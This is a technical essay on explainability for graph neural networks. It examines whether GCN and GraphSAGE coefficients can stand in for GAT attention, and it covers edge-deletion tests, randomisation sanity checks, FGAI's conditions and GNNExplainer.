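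Their preprint limits FGAI to models with attention and lists extending it to GCN and GraphSAGE as a goal for future work. The abstract of the version that Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* still describes FGAI as a modification of attention-based networks. Extending it would first require a replacement for the attention vector w, since all four conditions refer to it.

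## Do GCN and GraphSAGE already use a fixed form of attention?

GCN and mean GraphSAGE use a fixed weight where GAT uses an attention weight. The simplest way to extend attention-based explanations to these models is to treat the fixed weight as attention, which lets methods such as GATT be applied directly. The resulting scores have some theoretical support, but they depend only on the graph's edges, so they stay the same whatever the model has learned.

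### The case for calling the coefficients attention

Li and colleagues call the coefficients of GCN and mean GraphSAGE "static attention weights" and compare them directly with the weights that GAT learns. All of these numbers appear in the same place in their layer equation. A GAT would become an averaging model if training set the learned vector v to zero, because every score e_ij would be 0 and the softmax would give equal weights to a node and all its neighbours. In the four-node graph, t, a and b would each get a weight of 1/3 in t's new vector, as they do in GraphSAGE-GCN. The two networks would compute the same output, so it seems arbitrary to call 1/3 an attention weight only in the GAT. Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022) show in *Graph Attention Retrospective* that a more flexible attention mechanism also becomes plain graph convolution when its scale is zero.

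The best reply is that training could have given the GAT unequal weights, so we learn something about the model when we find equal ones. Training cannot change the 1/3 in GraphSAGE-GCN, so we learn from it only that t has two neighbours. This difference matters more than whether we call the fixed weights attention.

The argument also covers fewer models than it seems to. GCN's coefficients do not sum to one at each node (those entering t sum to 1.08 and those entering b to 0.91), so no choice of v makes a GAT reproduce them exactly. GraphSAGE with max-pooling or an LSTM has no coefficients.

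### Attention Graphs

El and colleagues built the same idea into a general framework. They classify graph networks by two properties: whether a node can attend only to its neighbours or to every node (sparse or dense), and whether the model learns the weights or takes them as given (learned or constant). A GAT-like layer is sparse and learned. Their "sparse and constant" layer uses GCN's coefficients:

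h_i′ = FFN( h_i + Σ_{j ∈ N(i)} 1/√(d_i d_j) · V_j )

V_j is a learned linear transformation of h_j, and FFN is a small feed-forward network. This is close to Kipf and Welling's GCN, but the node's own vector enters through a separate residual connection and the FFN does more than a single nonlinearity. El and colleagues also define two dense variants, one of which favours nodes that are close in the graph.

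To build an Attention Graph, they average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer and then multiply the results across layers. For two layers this is

A = A(2) A(1)

The entry in row t and column c is the sum, over every intermediate node j, of t's layer-two weight on j times j's layer-one weight on c. GATT uses the same kind of product to score messages, while an Attention Graph scores pairs of nodes.

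El and colleagues applied this to small models, with one or two layers and heads, on seven datasets. To test whether dense models recover the input graph, they kept only the strongest entries of each Attention Graph, about as many as the original graph has edges, and measured the overlap with an F1 score. The score was below 4 per cent for the unrestricted dense models and ranged from 28 to 86 per cent for those that favour nearby nodes. On graphs where linked nodes usually belong to different classes, the two dense variants reached similar accuracy with very different attention patterns. Each node attended mostly to itself in the models that favour nearby nodes, while all nodes attended to the same few "reference nodes" in the unrestricted ones.

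None of these analyses includes the sparse and constant variant. El and colleagues train it, but report only its accuracy. Its Attention Graph would in any case depend only on the list of edges, so training would not change it.

The accuracy figures are still useful, because the constant and learned variants differ only in the weights. These are the results for two layers and one head:

| Dataset | Constant coefficients | Learned attention |
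|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Citeseer | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Chameleon | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Squirrel | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Cornell | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Texas | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Wisconsin | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Learning the weights makes almost no difference on the two citation networks but a large difference on Chameleon and Squirrel, which are networks of linked Wikipedia articles. This is consistent with the idea that attention on citation networks does little more than averaging over neighbors, but doesn't prove it. The two dense variants are a reason not to infer similar workings from similar accuracy.

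El and colleagues mention that multiplying the matrices may miss the effect of nonlinearities between layers, and that averaging heads may oversimplify. The constant layer has another problem, because its matrix leaves out the residual connection. The matrix covers only neighbours, so the product of two such matrices contains only walks that move to a neighbour at both steps. In the four-node graph, the walks that end at t are c→a→t, t→a→t and t→b→t. Nodes a and b would therefore get a score of zero for t, although they are its neighbours and their features reach it through the residual connection. Adding self-loops to the matrix, as Kipf and Welling do, solves this.

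### GATT with GCN's coefficients

GATT's formula needs only one matrix of weights per layer, and GCN's coefficients, including the self-loops, can fill it. For target t in the four-node graph, the three messages from the earlier GAT example then score as follows:

| Message | Coefficient | GATT score for t |
|---|---|---|
| b to t | 1/√6 = 0.408 | 0.408 + 0.333 × 0.408 = 0.544 |
| a to t | 1/3 = 0.333 | 0.333 + 0.333 × 0.333 = 0.444 |
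| c to a | 1/√6 = 0.408 | 0.333 × 0.408 = 0.136 |

The message from b ranks first, ahead of a's, only because b has a lower degree (2 instead of 3). If we attached one more node to b, its coefficient would fall to 1/3 and the two messages would tie at 0.444. With a second extra node, b's message would drop to 0.385 and a's would rank first. The calculation doesn't use the features, even though a's feature is 4 and b's is 0.

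GATT reveals even less about mean GraphSAGE. The model multiplies the node's own vector by a separate matrix, so there is no natural coefficient for a step from a node to itself. If we set it to 1, the messages from a and b both score 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 1, and the message from c to a scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. The messages from a and b must tie because, when every neighbour has the same coefficient, GATT gives all messages into a node the same score, however many layers the model has. GATT can therefore show that near edges count for more than distant ones, but not which of t's neighbours mattered most.

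### GCN as a random walk

These scores do have a theoretical basis. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, studied how sensitive a node's final vector is to the input features of every other node. They define the influence of y on x as the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives of x's final vector with respect to y's features:

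I(x, y) = Σ | ∂h_x^(k) / ∂h_y^(0) |

Dividing each node's influence on x by the total over all nodes gives x's influence distribution. The theorem concerns a k-layer GCN that averages over each node and its neighbours, and it assumes that all paths through the network are active with the same probability ρ. Under that assumption, x's expected influence distribution equals the distribution of where a k-step random walk from x ends, if each step chooses uniformly among the current node and its neighbours.

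The proof expands the derivative into a sum over walks. Each walk contributes the product of its averaging coefficients, the weight matrices, and a set of switches that are 1 where a ReLU lets the signal through and 0 where it blocks it. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, restate the result in a convenient form:

E[ ∂H_j / ∂X_i ] = ρ · W_L ⋯ W_1 · [M^L]_ji

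Here X_i holds the input features of node i, H_j is the output for node j, M is the transition matrix of the random walk, and L is the number of layers. The factor ρ and the weight matrices are the same for every source node i, so they cancel when we normalise, leaving only the random-walk term.

For Kipf and Welling's symmetric coefficients, Xu and colleagues derive nearly the same result, with a small difference that depends on the degrees of the two nodes. They also plot the influence distributions of trained GCNs for a few nodes and find them close to the random walk. GCNs with residual connections roughly match a "lazy" walk, which is more likely to stay at its current node. GraphSAGE treats the node's own vector separately, which is a similar shortcut, so a lazy walk may be the better comparison for GraphSAGE, although the plots do not include it.

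Ma, Ding and Mei used the theorem to disrupt a GCN without access to its parameters or predictions. They added a small disturbance to the features of 1 per cent of the nodes, choosing those where random walks from all over the graph were most likely to end. On Citeseer, this raised the model's total loss much more than choosing nodes by degree or by betweenness, which measures how many shortest paths pass through a node. We can therefore learn a good deal about how sensitive a GCN is on average from the graph alone.

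It was much less informative about individual labels. When the attack could not use the 10 per cent of nodes with the highest degrees, it lowered accuracy from 75.1 to 69.9 per cent, compared with 71.3 per cent for randomly chosen nodes. When it could not use the top 30 per cent, it did no better than random choice (72.9 against 72.6 per cent). Ma, Ding and Mei's explanation is that the chosen nodes tend to affect the same targets.

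The theorem does not explain single predictions, because its expectation treats the ReLU switches as random. In an actual prediction, the input and the trained weights determine every switch. For example, suppose an averaging GCN on the four-node graph has one unit per layer, weights of 1 and a first-layer bias of −1. Before the bias is added, the averaged features are 1.67 at t, 2.33 at a and 0.5 at b, so the first-layer unit is on at t and a but off at b. This blocks both walks that pass through b's layer-one vector, b→b→t and t→b→t.

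| Source node | Random walk | Actual influence on t |
|---|---|---|
| t | 0.389 | 0.333 |
| a | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| b | 0.278 | 0.167 |
| c | 0.111 | 0.167 |

In the random walk, b ranks above a. In this prediction, a has twice b's influence.

An even more basic obstacle is that the weight matrices cancel, so two averaging GCNs of the same depth on the same graph have the same expected influence distribution, even if one predicts a paper's topic and the other its year of publication. An explanation that is identical for both cannot show why either made its prediction. Influence also measures only sensitivity, so a node can have a high influence score while its actual features contribute nothing, as with b, whose feature is zero.

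Xu and colleagues add that models such as GAT resemble a biased random walk, in which the attention weights replace the equal probabilities. GATT's score for an edge is the expected number of times such a walk crosses it. But the analogy is looser for GAT, because changing a feature also changes the attention weights, and the product of weights omits this effect.

### How close learned attention comes to fixed coefficients

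If a trained GAT ends up with nearly equal weights, the difference between learned and fixed attention is small in practice. Li and colleagues measured this on three citation networks and on PPI, a dataset of protein interactions in which the model predicts the functions of each protein. They first computed the entropy of the weights entering each node:

H_i = −Σ_j α_ij log α_ij

Entropy is highest when all the weights are equal and falls to zero when one neighbour gets all the weight. Li and colleagues plotted its distribution over all nodes for GAT's learned weights, for equal weights and for GCN's coefficients, which they rescaled to add up to one. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the distribution for the learned weights looked like the one for equal weights and differed slightly from GCN's. On PPI, it looked very different from both.

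Entropy measures only how spread out the weights are, not which neighbours they favour. The table gives a more direct measure, the largest difference between any two weights entering the same node, averaged over all nodes and heads. The Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed models have two layers, and the PPI models have three.

| Dataset | Layer one | Layer two | Layer three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.006 | 0.007 | – |
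| Citeseer | 0.001 | 0.009 | – |
| Pubmed | 0.013 | 0.052 | – |
| PPI, 5% of nodes used for training | 0.286 | 0.648 | 0.730 |
| PPI, 79% of nodes used for training | 0.435 | 0.753 | 0.895 |

On Cora, the average weight on a node's own vector was 0.275, so a gap of 0.006 is tiny. In the last layer of the PPI model trained on more nodes, the largest weight averaged 0.905, so a typical head put almost all its weight on one node. Different heads also gave more weight to different neighbours on PPI, while on Cora the heads were practically identical.

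An average gap of 0.006 could hide exceptions, since a gap of 0.6 at one node in a hundred and none elsewhere would give the same average. But Li and colleagues also found that, on the citation networks, the derivatives of each node's new vector with respect to its neighbours' vectors were about as evenly spread as equal weights. Within a single layer, the GAT was therefore about equally sensitive to each neighbour.

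How close the weights are to equal depends on the dataset and, to some extent, on the training set-up. When Li and colleagues trained three-layer GATs on small subgraphs of Cora and tested them on unseen ones, the first-layer gap rose about elevenfold, from 0.006 to 0.067, though it remained far below PPI's figures.

*Graph Attention Retrospective* offers a possible reason for equal weights. Fountoulakis and colleagues analyse artificial graphs with two classes of node. The features of each class scatter around a centre, μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ. Nodes of the same class are linked with probability p, and nodes of different classes with probability q. Ideally, attention would separate links within a class from links between classes.

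In the "easy" regime, the ratio ‖μ‖/σ grows faster than √(log n), where n is the number of nodes. A suitable attention mechanism can then separate the two kinds of link and classify every node correctly, but it isn't needed, because a linear classifier that ignores the graph also classifies every node correctly. Even in this regime, the original GAT's single-layer scoring function cannot fully separate the links, though a two-layer one can.

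In the "hard" regime, the centres are closer together. No attention mechanism can reliably separate all the links if ‖μ‖/σ is below √(2 log n), which is about 4 for a graph of Cora's size. At a ratio of 1, every mechanism misjudges at least 5 per cent of the links between classes. If the ratio stays bounded as the graph grows, almost every node in the original GAT gives at least 90 per cent of its neighbours in each class a weight of order 1/|N(i)|. This result is weaker than Li and colleagues' measurements, because weights "of order" 1/|N(i)| can still differ by a constant factor, such as three or ten.

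Fountoulakis and colleagues also ran experiments on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Arxiv. The average attention weights were close to equal when the class centres were close together, and higher for links within a class when the centres were far apart. The researchers used the true labels to move the class centres, and set the attention parameters by formula instead of training them. The experiments therefore show what the mechanism can do at each distance, but not how far apart the class centres are in the real Cora or how a trained GAT weights its links.

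The two regimes do not explain the results on PPI either. A network that ignored the graph scored only 0.422 on PPI in Xu and colleagues' experiments, against 0.968 for a GAT. The features alone are far from sufficient, yet Li and colleagues found very uneven attention. The theory covers two classes and a single layer, so it may not transfer to deeper models on a dataset with 121 labels.

Equal weights can also be the better choice. In *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved for a simplified attention mechanism that plain averaging works better when the features are noisy and the links are informative, because weights computed from noisy features add more noise. They then added random noise to the features of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. A GAT was ahead of a GCN when there was little noise, but the GCN overtook it as the noise increased. If the GAT's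 weights were nearly equal, its lead must have come from something else, such as the way the two models scale their messages.

### How much of GATT's success could come from the graph?

GATT's correlation of 0.85 on Cora would mostly reflect the graph's structure if the GAT it was measured on had weights as equal as those Li and colleagues measured. Shin and colleagues' test can give a high correlation even when the weights are nearly equal. For example, if four scores enter a node and all are 1, each weight is 0.25, and setting one score to zero lowers its weight to 0.11. The effect on the target would tend to be larger for edges close to it and smaller for edges that share a node with many others. GATT's scores follow the same pattern when the weights are equal. The match would not be perfect, because the messages also matter.

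But the two studies trained different GATs. Li and colleagues used the original GAT code with its best reported settings and several heads. Shin and colleagues' Cora model had one head and 64 hidden dimensions, and they trained it for 60 epochs on 100 labelled papers per class. They do not report how equal its attention weights were. The figure of 0.006 may not apply to their model, given the elevenfold difference between Li and colleagues' two Cora set-ups.

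A degree-only baseline would show how much the learned attention weights contribute. It would replace every attention weight in GATT's formula with 1/(|N(i)| + 1), leave the trained GAT unchanged, and repeat the test on the same edges. A correlation near 0.85 would mean the learned weights add little on Cora, and a much lower one would mean they matter. Shin and colleagues did not include this baseline in their main faithfulness comparison, and all three architectures they tested have attention.

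A deletion test of the same scores on a trained GCN or GraphSAGE would show directly how well fixed coefficients explain these models. A good result on Cora would not extend to graphs like Infection, where finding the right path requires unequal weights.

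## What goes wrong when the weights are not learned?

GATT's formula works with fixed coefficients as well as attention weights, but using them causes several problems. More computation or a clear convention can solve some of these. Others remain however the coefficients are combined, because the coefficients lack information that an explanation needs. The most serious problem is that fixed coefficients contain nothing the model has learned. This rules out explaining GCN and GraphSAGE from their coefficients alone, but not from their weight matrices and activations, which do contain what the model has learned.

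### The coefficients ignore features, classes and training

Suppose a one-layer mean GraphSAGE predicts the topic of paper t, which cites papers a and b. The features record whether a paper contains the words "gene" and "robot". Paper a contains only "gene", so its vector is (1, 0), and paper b contains only "robot", so its vector is (0, 1). The trained matrix for neighbours, W_2, has one row per topic: (1, 0) for biology and (0, 1) for robotics.

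Both messages have a coefficient of 1/2. Before the nonlinearity, paper a adds 1/2 to the biology score and nothing to the robotics score, while b adds 1/2 to robotics and nothing to biology. If training had produced the two rows in reverse order, a would support robotics and b biology. If a did not contain "gene", it would support neither. The coefficients would still be 1/2 in either case.

GCN and GraphSAGE can still favour one neighbour over another through their weight matrices and activations. Lu and colleagues make this explicit by writing a network's output as a sum of products. Each product typically contains edge coefficients, one input feature, entries of the weight matrices, and "activation patterns", which are the ratios between the output and input of each nonlinearity. When GATT is applied to a GCN, it uses only the edge coefficients.

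In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a simple test to detect this kind of failure in methods that score an image's pixels by their importance to a classifier. They explained a trained network's prediction, replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, and applied the same method again. They randomised the layers cumulatively from the output downwards, and also one at a time. If the explanations before and after randomisation are alike, the method cannot be describing what the network learned.

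Plain gradients changed substantially when Inception v3, a large image classifier, no longer had any of its learned weights. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, still gave almost the same picture. Its pictures looked much like the output of a program that traces outlines in an image without using any model. They looked convincing because a bird's outline is a plausible reason for the label "bird".

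Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95 per cent of them, then compared explanations of these networks with explanations of normally trained ones. An explanation that is the same for both cannot depend on the relationship between the images and their true labels.

Fixed coefficients always fail both tests because training does not change them. On the four-node graph, GATT's scores are identical for a trained GCN, one with random weights, and one trained on shuffled labels.

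Later work has criticised the parameter test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that an explanation can do well just by containing random noise, because the noise differs between runs. It also shows that randomising the upper layers leaves some statistics of the network's activations nearly unchanged, so a good explanation may legitimately keep some of its original form. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test.

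These criticisms make passing a randomisation test weaker evidence and partially failing it harder to interpret. They do not weaken the case against fixed coefficients, which stay the same under any randomisation and for any task on the same graph.

Researchers have adapted the parameter randomisation test to graphs. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) recommends comparing the attribution scores for a trained model with those for a randomly initialised one. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) randomised the last layer and measured how many edges in the explanation changed. Its explanations passed, and they changed little when the prediction stayed the same. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based weather and ocean models, used both parameter randomisation and deletion tests on forecasts of Hurricane Laura. It rightly treats sensitivity to the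 parameters and faithfulness as separate properties, since an explanation can change with the parameters and still be wrong.

A GAT might also do badly on this test. Li and colleagues found nearly equal attention weights on Cora, and if a randomly initialised GAT also gives nearly equal weights, its GATT scores will be close to those of the trained model. But that result would depend on the particular GAT and dataset, whereas we know that a GCN will do badly without having to train it.

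Adebayo and colleagues add that an explanation that ignores the parameters may still describe the architecture. GCN's coefficients show which nodes' features can reach the target and how strongly the graph alone would weight them. That could help explain why a GCN cannot use information from three edges away, but it cannot, even in principle, explain why the model predicted biology rather than robotics.

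### GraphSAGE's self-loop has no weight on a common scale

GATT needs a weight for the step from a node to itself. GraphSAGE has none, because it uses separate matrices for the node (W_1) and its neighbours (W_2).

The previous section set the missing weight to 1, but any other number would be just as defensible. Call it s. In a two-layer mean GraphSAGE on the four-node graph, the scores for target t are then

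a to t: 1/2 + s · 1/2

c to a: 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4

The model and its prediction are the same for all three values of s, but the message from a to t scores twice as much as the one from c to a when s = 0, four times as much when s = 1, and eight times as much when s = 3.

Setting s from the relative sizes of the two matrices would still be misleading. For example, W_1 might keep only the word "gene" and W_2 only the word "robot". The self-loop would then preserve everything about one word and nothing about the other, so no single value of s could describe both.

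GraphSAGE multiplies a node's own features and those aggregated from its neighbors by separate matrices, so in principle the self-loop can't be given a single weight, s. But GraphSAGE then adds the two results, so their contributions to any coordinate are directly comparable, and a method that measures contributions at that point doesn't need s. Lu and colleagues keep separate terms for the two matrices in their expansion, so methods of that kind only have to keep track of which terms belong to which matrix.

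A further complication is that Hamilton and colleagues rescale every vector to length one, so the contributions of separate messages no longer simply add up. Suppose one message supplies the first coordinate of the vector (3, 4) and another supplies the second. Rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8). Without the second message, the vector is (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0). The first coordinate rises from 0.6 to 1 although its own message has not changed. Software can still calculate this effect exactly.

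### Max-pooling, LSTMs and sampling

Max-pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate. If two neighbours send the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 3), the result is (4, 3), with one coordinate from each neighbour. A weighted sum can imitate this particular case by giving both messages a weight of 1. But suppose the messages have a third coordinate, and both have a 1 there:

max of (4, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) = (4, 3, 1)

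A weighted sum needs weights of 1 and 1 to produce the 4 and the 3. Those weights make the third coordinate 2 instead of 1, so no choice of one weight per edge reproduces the result.

A separate number for each edge and coordinate can represent max-pooling. The first neighbour gets a 1 for the first coordinate and a 0 for the second, the other neighbour gets the reverse, and a tie-breaking rule decides the third. These numbers are easy to record while the model runs. They also depend on the features and the trained parameters, so in this respect max-pooling is closer to attention than mean aggregation is.

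These records cannot be reliably reduced to one score by counting the coordinates each neighbour supplies, because a neighbour that supplies one coordinate may determine the class while another supplies 60 that have no effect on the next layer. Better engineering could make it practical to trace each coordinate through the later layers, but it would not provide the single coefficient that is missing in principle.

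Max-pooling also complicates deletion tests. If the two largest values that neighbours send in some coordinate are 4 and 3.9, the neighbour sending 4 supplies the whole result, but deleting it lowers the result by only 0.1. If both send 4, deleting either one leaves the result unchanged, although deleting both would lower it. A test that removes one edge at a time can therefore miss evidence that several neighbours share.

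Multiplying a message by zero does not always remove it, either. If two messages are −2 and −3, the maximum is −2. Multiplying the first by zero turns it into 0, which becomes the new maximum, whereas real deletion would leave −3. *Differentiable graph-structured models for inverse design of lattice materials* (2023) solves this by replacing a masked message with the smallest value among all the messages:

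new message = M · message + (1 − M) · smallest value

Here M is 1 for a kept edge and 0 for a removed one. Hamilton and colleagues' version avoids the problem in most cases because it applies ReLU before taking the maximum. No message is then negative, so a zeroed message cannot be the maximum if any other message is positive.

The LSTM aggregator depends on the order in which it receives the neighbours. The same is true of a much simpler rule that halves the running total and then adds the next message. If a sends 4 and b sends 0, the order a, b gives 2 and the order b, a gives 4, so the contribution of a doubles only because a comes last. An LSTM learns how much to keep at each step, and the effect of one message can also depend on the others, so a message has no simple coefficient even in a fixed order.

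An explainer can record the random order that GraphSAGE used and explain that run, or it can average over many orders. Ten neighbours have 3,628,800 possible orders, so in practice it would have to average over a sample. These are engineering solutions to the randomness, but neither supplies the missing coefficient, which is again a problem of principle.

GraphSAGE's neighbour sampling changes the computation tree. If node t has two neighbours, a and b, with features 4 and 0, the mean over both is 2. When GraphSAGE samples only one of them, the mean is 4 if it draws a and 0 if it draws b. The message from a has coefficient 1 in half of the runs and is absent from the others. GraphSAGE also draws a new sample for each layer, so an edge may be used in one layer and not in the other within the same prediction.

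If a system samples neighbours when making predictions, an explanation based on all neighbours may not match the prediction that someone received. This is purely an engineering problem, and the system would need to store the sample along with the prediction. DGL's *6.7 Exact Offline Inference on Large Graphs*, part of the user guide for a graph-learning library, says it is usually better to use all neighbours when making predictions, to remove the randomness. On large graphs this requires computing one layer at a time for all nodes, because full neighbourhoods quickly exceed a graphics processor's memory.

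### Deleting an edge changes other messages in a GCN

GCN's coefficients depend on node degrees, so the two kinds of removal that Di Mauro and colleagues compared can lead to opposite conclusions about the same edge.

Take a two-layer GCN on the four-node graph, with no nonlinearity and with all its weights equal to 1. The features are t = 1, a = 4, b = 0 and c = 2. In layer one, the vectors that matter for t become

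t: 1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 4 + 0.408 · 0 = 1.667

a: 1/3 · 4 + 1/3 · 1 + 0.408 · 2 = 2.483

b: 1/2 · 0 + 0.408 · 1 = 0.408

Layer two combines them into the output for t:

1/3 · 1.667 + 1/3 · 2.483 + 0.408 · 0.408 = 1.55

One way to remove edge a–t is to set its messages to zero in both directions and both layers, leaving all other coefficients unchanged. Only t's own feature then contributes to the output, with 1/9 coming through t's self-loops and 1/6 through b, for a total of 0.278.

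The other way is to delete the edge from the graph and recompute the degrees. Node t then has degree 2 instead of 3, so its self-loop and its edge with b both have a coefficient of 1/2. The output is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. The edge's apparent effect is 1.27 by the first method and 1.05 by the second.

For the other two edges, even the direction of the effect depends on the method:

| Edge removed | Output with messages set to zero | Output with edge deleted and degrees recomputed |
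|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| a–t | 0.278 | 0.5 |
| t–b | 1.383 | 2.111 |
| a–c | 1.278 | 1.805 |

Setting the messages between t and b to zero lowers the output, because some of t's own feature travels to b and back. Deleting the edge between them raises the output, because b adds nothing of its own and its edge had been reducing the coefficients on the other messages to t. Without the edge, the coefficient on a's message to t rises from 0.333 to 0.408, and the one on t's self-loop rises from 0.333 to 0.5.

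Edges that carry no information to the target can also affect its prediction. Suppose c has another neighbour, d. Node d is three edges from t, so its feature cannot reach t in two layers, and GATT gives the message from d to c a score of zero. But the edge raises c's degree from 2 to 3, which weakens c's message to a and lowers the output for t from 1.55 to 1.50. This would not happen in a two-layer mean GraphSAGE, where a message's coefficient depends only on how many neighbours the receiving node has.

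Existing tools differ on which kind of removal they use. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, look for the smallest set of edges whose deletion changes the predicted class. They multiply the adjacency matrix A entry by entry by a matrix P, which contains a 0 for each deleted edge and a 1 elsewhere, and they use

D̄^(−1/2) (P ⊙ A + I) D̄^(−1/2)

in place of the original coefficient matrix. D̄ contains the new degrees, so this is deletion with recomputed degrees. The identity matrix I keeps all the self-loops, because Lucic and colleagues want each node to retain its own information.

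In contrast, the GCN layer in the tutorial for PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph networks, computes its coefficients before message passing. An explainer that masks the messages in such a layer leaves the degrees unchanged. In the example, masking would show that edge t–b supports the output, while deleting the edge would show that it works against the output.

Each answer is right for a different question. Someone who asks what the model would have predicted if t had not cited b needs to delete the edge and recompute the degrees, because t would have had fewer citations. Someone who asks which messages make up the existing prediction should leave the degrees alone, because the coefficients on those messages were computed from the original degrees.

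Updating the coefficients after an edge is removed is not difficult. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018) gives an exact formula for updating any entry of the squared coefficient matrix after adding or removing one edge, without recomputing the whole matrix. That matrix is all a two-layer linear GCN uses from the graph. The obstacle is engineering, as long as researchers state which kind of removal they mean.

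### Why GAT's intervention has no direct counterpart

Shin and colleagues weaken an edge in GAT by changing its score before the softmax. They avoid setting the attention weight to zero after the softmax because the remaining weights would no longer add up to one, as they always do in a normal run. GCN has only the final coefficient, with no score or softmax before it.

Treating the coefficients as if they came from a softmax doesn't solve the problem. In mean GraphSAGE, node t gives each of its two neighbours a coefficient of 1/2, which a softmax gives for any two equal scores. As with GAT, the effect of setting one score to zero depends on how high the scores are, but here the tester would have to invent the scores. GCN's coefficients can't be treated as softmax outputs, because the coefficients entering a node do not generally add up to one.

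Setting a GCN message to zero resembles the step that Shin and colleagues rejected, because the remaining coefficients no longer match the degrees of any graph without that edge. Deleting the edge makes the coefficients consistent, but the resulting graph may be unlike those the model saw in training. *RADE* (2026) trains a model while randomly adding and dropping edges, which might make deletion tests more reliable, but it requires training a new model.

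A gentler option is to reduce the edge's weight in the graph. The GCN layer in *SAGE* (2026), a graph-based memory system unrelated to GraphSAGE, allows edge weights w_ij other than 1. An edge's coefficient is w_ij/√(d_i d_j), where each degree is the sum of the node's edge weights. In the example, lowering the weight of a–t from 1 to 0.5 reduces the output from 1.55 to 1.22. Every coefficient is then consistent with the weighted graph, but the choice of 0.5 is arbitrary, and such a graph is outside the training data of a GCN trained only on unweighted edges.

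Nothing in a GCN plays the role of the attention score, so a test that relies on that score cannot have an exact counterpart. GCN explanations can still be tested in other ways. To compare GAT and GCN fairly, researchers could set the same messages to zero in both models and accept the unusual totals that result.

### Which of FGAI's conditions still make sense?

FGAI's four conditions require a new attention vector w̃ to keep the original vector's top edges and predictions, and to keep both stable under noise. Hu and colleagues tested FGAI only on models with attention, so the argument below rests on their definitions, not on experiments.

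**Similarity of interpretability** compares the top k entries of w̃ with those of the original attention w. This condition can't apply as intended to a GCN, even in principle, because a GCN has no learned w to preserve. Using the GCN's fixed coefficients instead would force the new explanation to agree with a ranking by degree, and using attention from a GAT trained on the same data would make it agree with a different model. The scores of a post hoc method could also serve as the reference, but FGAI would then inherit that method's mistakes.

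Mean GraphSAGE raises another difficulty because it gives all neighbours equal weight. By Hu and colleagues' definition, an entry belongs to the top k only if at most k entries, including itself, are at least as large. If k = 1 and two neighbours have weight 1/2 each, two entries meet that threshold for each neighbour, so neither belongs to the top 1. The top set is then empty, and the overlap is zero even when w̃ and w are identical. A tie-breaking rule would fix the definition, but the choice of top neighbour would be arbitrary.

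**Stability of interpretability** holds trivially when the features or the model's parameters change, because fixed coefficients keep the same ranking. But Hu and colleagues' condition adds noise directly to the weights. Equal weights fail it, because even the smallest amount of noise can decide which neighbour ranks first.

GCN's coefficients can meet this condition. The message from b to t has a coefficient of 0.408 and the one from a to t has 0.333, so b stays first under any noise vector shorter than about 0.05. This only reflects the difference between the degrees of a and b, and it doesn't protect the ranking against changes to the graph. As the previous section showed, attaching two more nodes to b is enough to put a first. The condition is easy to state and check, but the problem is again one of principle, because whether fixed coefficients meet it has nothing to do with what the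 model learned.

**Closeness of prediction** is easier to transfer. The explainer can replace the fixed coefficients of a trained GCN with adjustable weights and require the output to stay nearly the same:

h_i′ = σ( Σ_{j ∈ N(i) ∪ {i}} w̃_ij · W h_j )

Inserting such weights is straightforward. *SAGE* already multiplies each GCN message by an extra gate, with the gates on self-loops fixed at 1.

The original coefficients meet this condition perfectly because they leave the output unchanged. Many other weights also meet it, so closeness alone cannot show whether a node such as b matters. In a single linear layer on the four-node graph, b's message to t is zero, so w̃_tb could be 0 or 100 without affecting the prediction for t.

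Stability of prediction also transfers once the model has adjustable weights. In the same layer, changing the weight on a's message by 0.1 changes the output by 0.4, while changing the weight on b's message has no effect. Unlike the ranking of fixed coefficients, the size of this change depends on the features, and in a trained model it also depends on W.

The remaining obstacles to meeting the two conditions on predictions are therefore engineering problems. Together, the conditions can show whether a set of inserted weights preserves the model's behaviour, but they give no reason to change the original coefficients. The weights become informative only with a further requirement, such as preserving the prediction with as few edges as possible.

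## Can edge weights be learned for a trained GCN or GraphSAGE?

Edge weights can be learned for a trained GCN or GraphSAGE without changing the model. An explainer puts an adjustable weight on each message and searches for the fewest edges that preserve a prediction. The resulting weights depend on the features and on what the model has learned, and they act somewhat like an attention layer added after training. The selected edges would be enough for the prediction, but the model may have used many others. The weights can also differ a lot from one run to the next.

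### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced the first general method of this kind. It looks for a small subgraph S, including the features of its nodes, that has as much mutual information as possible with the prediction Y:

mutual information = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty in the model's output. The first term is constant because the model is frozen, so the best subgraph is the one that makes the output least uncertain.

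A graph with n edges has 2ⁿ possible sets of edges, which is usually too many to try. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values by gradient descent to minimise

−log P( predicted class | A ⊙ m, X ) + λ · Σ m_ij

A is the adjacency matrix, m holds the mask values, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The first term keeps the predicted class likely, and the second penalises large explanations. Another term pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1, and a separate mask selects node features. After 100 to 300 training steps, the explainer discards the edges with low mask values.

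The size penalty makes the weights more informative than FGAI's conditions on predictions could. Those conditions could not determine the weight on b's zero message to t, but the penalty pushes it to 0.

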